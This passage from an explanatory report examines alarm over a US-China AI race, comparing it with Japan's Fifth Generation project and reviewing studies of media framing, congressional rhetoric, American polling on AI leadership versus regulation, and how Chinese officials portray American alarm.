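The third alarm was about computers. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government program to build machines that could reason and understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could come to dominate computing. The worry was reasonable, since Japanese companies were already beating American ones in memory chips. The project built working machines, but they had little commercial success because ordinary computers improved quickly. The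 Pentagon responded to Japan's project with the Strategic Computing program, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. It fell well short of its goals for machine intelligence, though some of its computing research proved useful. Congress also made it easier for competing companies to do research together.

The alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project was about a plan, whereas R1 and K3 are products people already use. Japan was also an American ally, so a Japanese lead threatened American sales much more than American security. The Fifth Generation is a better comparison for China's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A government's published target is good evidence of what it wants, but it says little about whether the government will succeed.

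These cases are famous partly because the fears turned out to be exaggerated, so they don't show that alarms are usually wrong. Americans have also underestimated rivals. In 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### Does talk of China change opinion?

For *Contending Frames*, CSET searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common, but the paper suggests that most coverage of AI may avoid political commentary altogether. An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes*, found that the French and Russian governments were the institutions outside the United States most often linked with using the race to motivate people. The data in both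 studies end years before R1 was released.

For Congress, the evidence is more anecdotal. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by a witness at three hearings, calls the race with China the "dominant congressional concern" about AI, though this is an informed impression rather than a count. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that both parties use the race to justify very different policies. For example, the Kentucky Republican Andy Barr was ready to tell a hearing that the United States was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power plants.

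Many Americans already think China is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 36 percent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 percent said the United States was. Another 18 percent thought they were about equal, and a third weren't sure. K3 came out more than two weeks after the survey, so it can't have caused these views. The public also leaned towards China in 2018, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. That year, 52 percent of Americans rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent for U.S. research, although slightly more rated U.S. research the best (10 percent, against 7 percent for China's).

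The share of Americans who say U.S. leadership in AI is important depends on how pollsters ask. In the Pew survey, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans rated its importance at six or more out of ten. A six is barely above the middle of the scale, so the two results may not be far apart. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. It infers that the worry comes more from general views of China than from views about AI.

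People can want the United States to lead in AI and still support rules. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, but gives no percentages. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll paid for by a coalition of artists and writers who want AI companies restrained. The advocacy group America's New Majority Project found that the threat of a Chinese lead can reduce support for restrictions, though even then only a minority favored rapid development.

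Polls like these can show that people put rules ahead of the race when asked to choose. To test whether talk of a race changes their minds, researchers have to assign people different messages at random. GovAI did this in its 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, with a quote from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. A control group read no article. The message about staying ahead made little difference. The Musk version lowered agreement with more military spending on AI by 27 percent, while the Hawking version had no clear effect.

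This is only weak evidence that race talk doesn't work. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so GovAI compared different messages about a race and didn't test the effect of mentioning one. The survey is also eight years old, and people who read one short article may react differently from people who hear about China for months. How much R1 and K3 changed American support for AI rules or spending is still largely unknown.

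### How China describes the alarm

Chinese officials usually present American alarm as an excuse for holding China back. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs," as Abiri reports. When governments began banning DeepSeek in February 2025, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicizing trade and technology.

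Chinese state media and commentators also treat the alarm as a compliment, for example by attributing the AI talks to American fear of losing. These messages serve Beijing's interests by letting it take credit for China's progress and blame the United States for China's difficulties. They deserve the same skepticism as warnings from American companies that want contracts.

American race talk may have effects in China, though. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes an experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, of the AI competition or of American sanctions. The study found that the reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and it suggests nationalism as the likely reason. This single experiment on data sharing provides little evidence about what Chinese leaders will do.

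Officials and researchers may feel the pressure more directly. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues think China may not be racing to superintelligence now, but could feel forced to start if it comes to believe the United States is racing.
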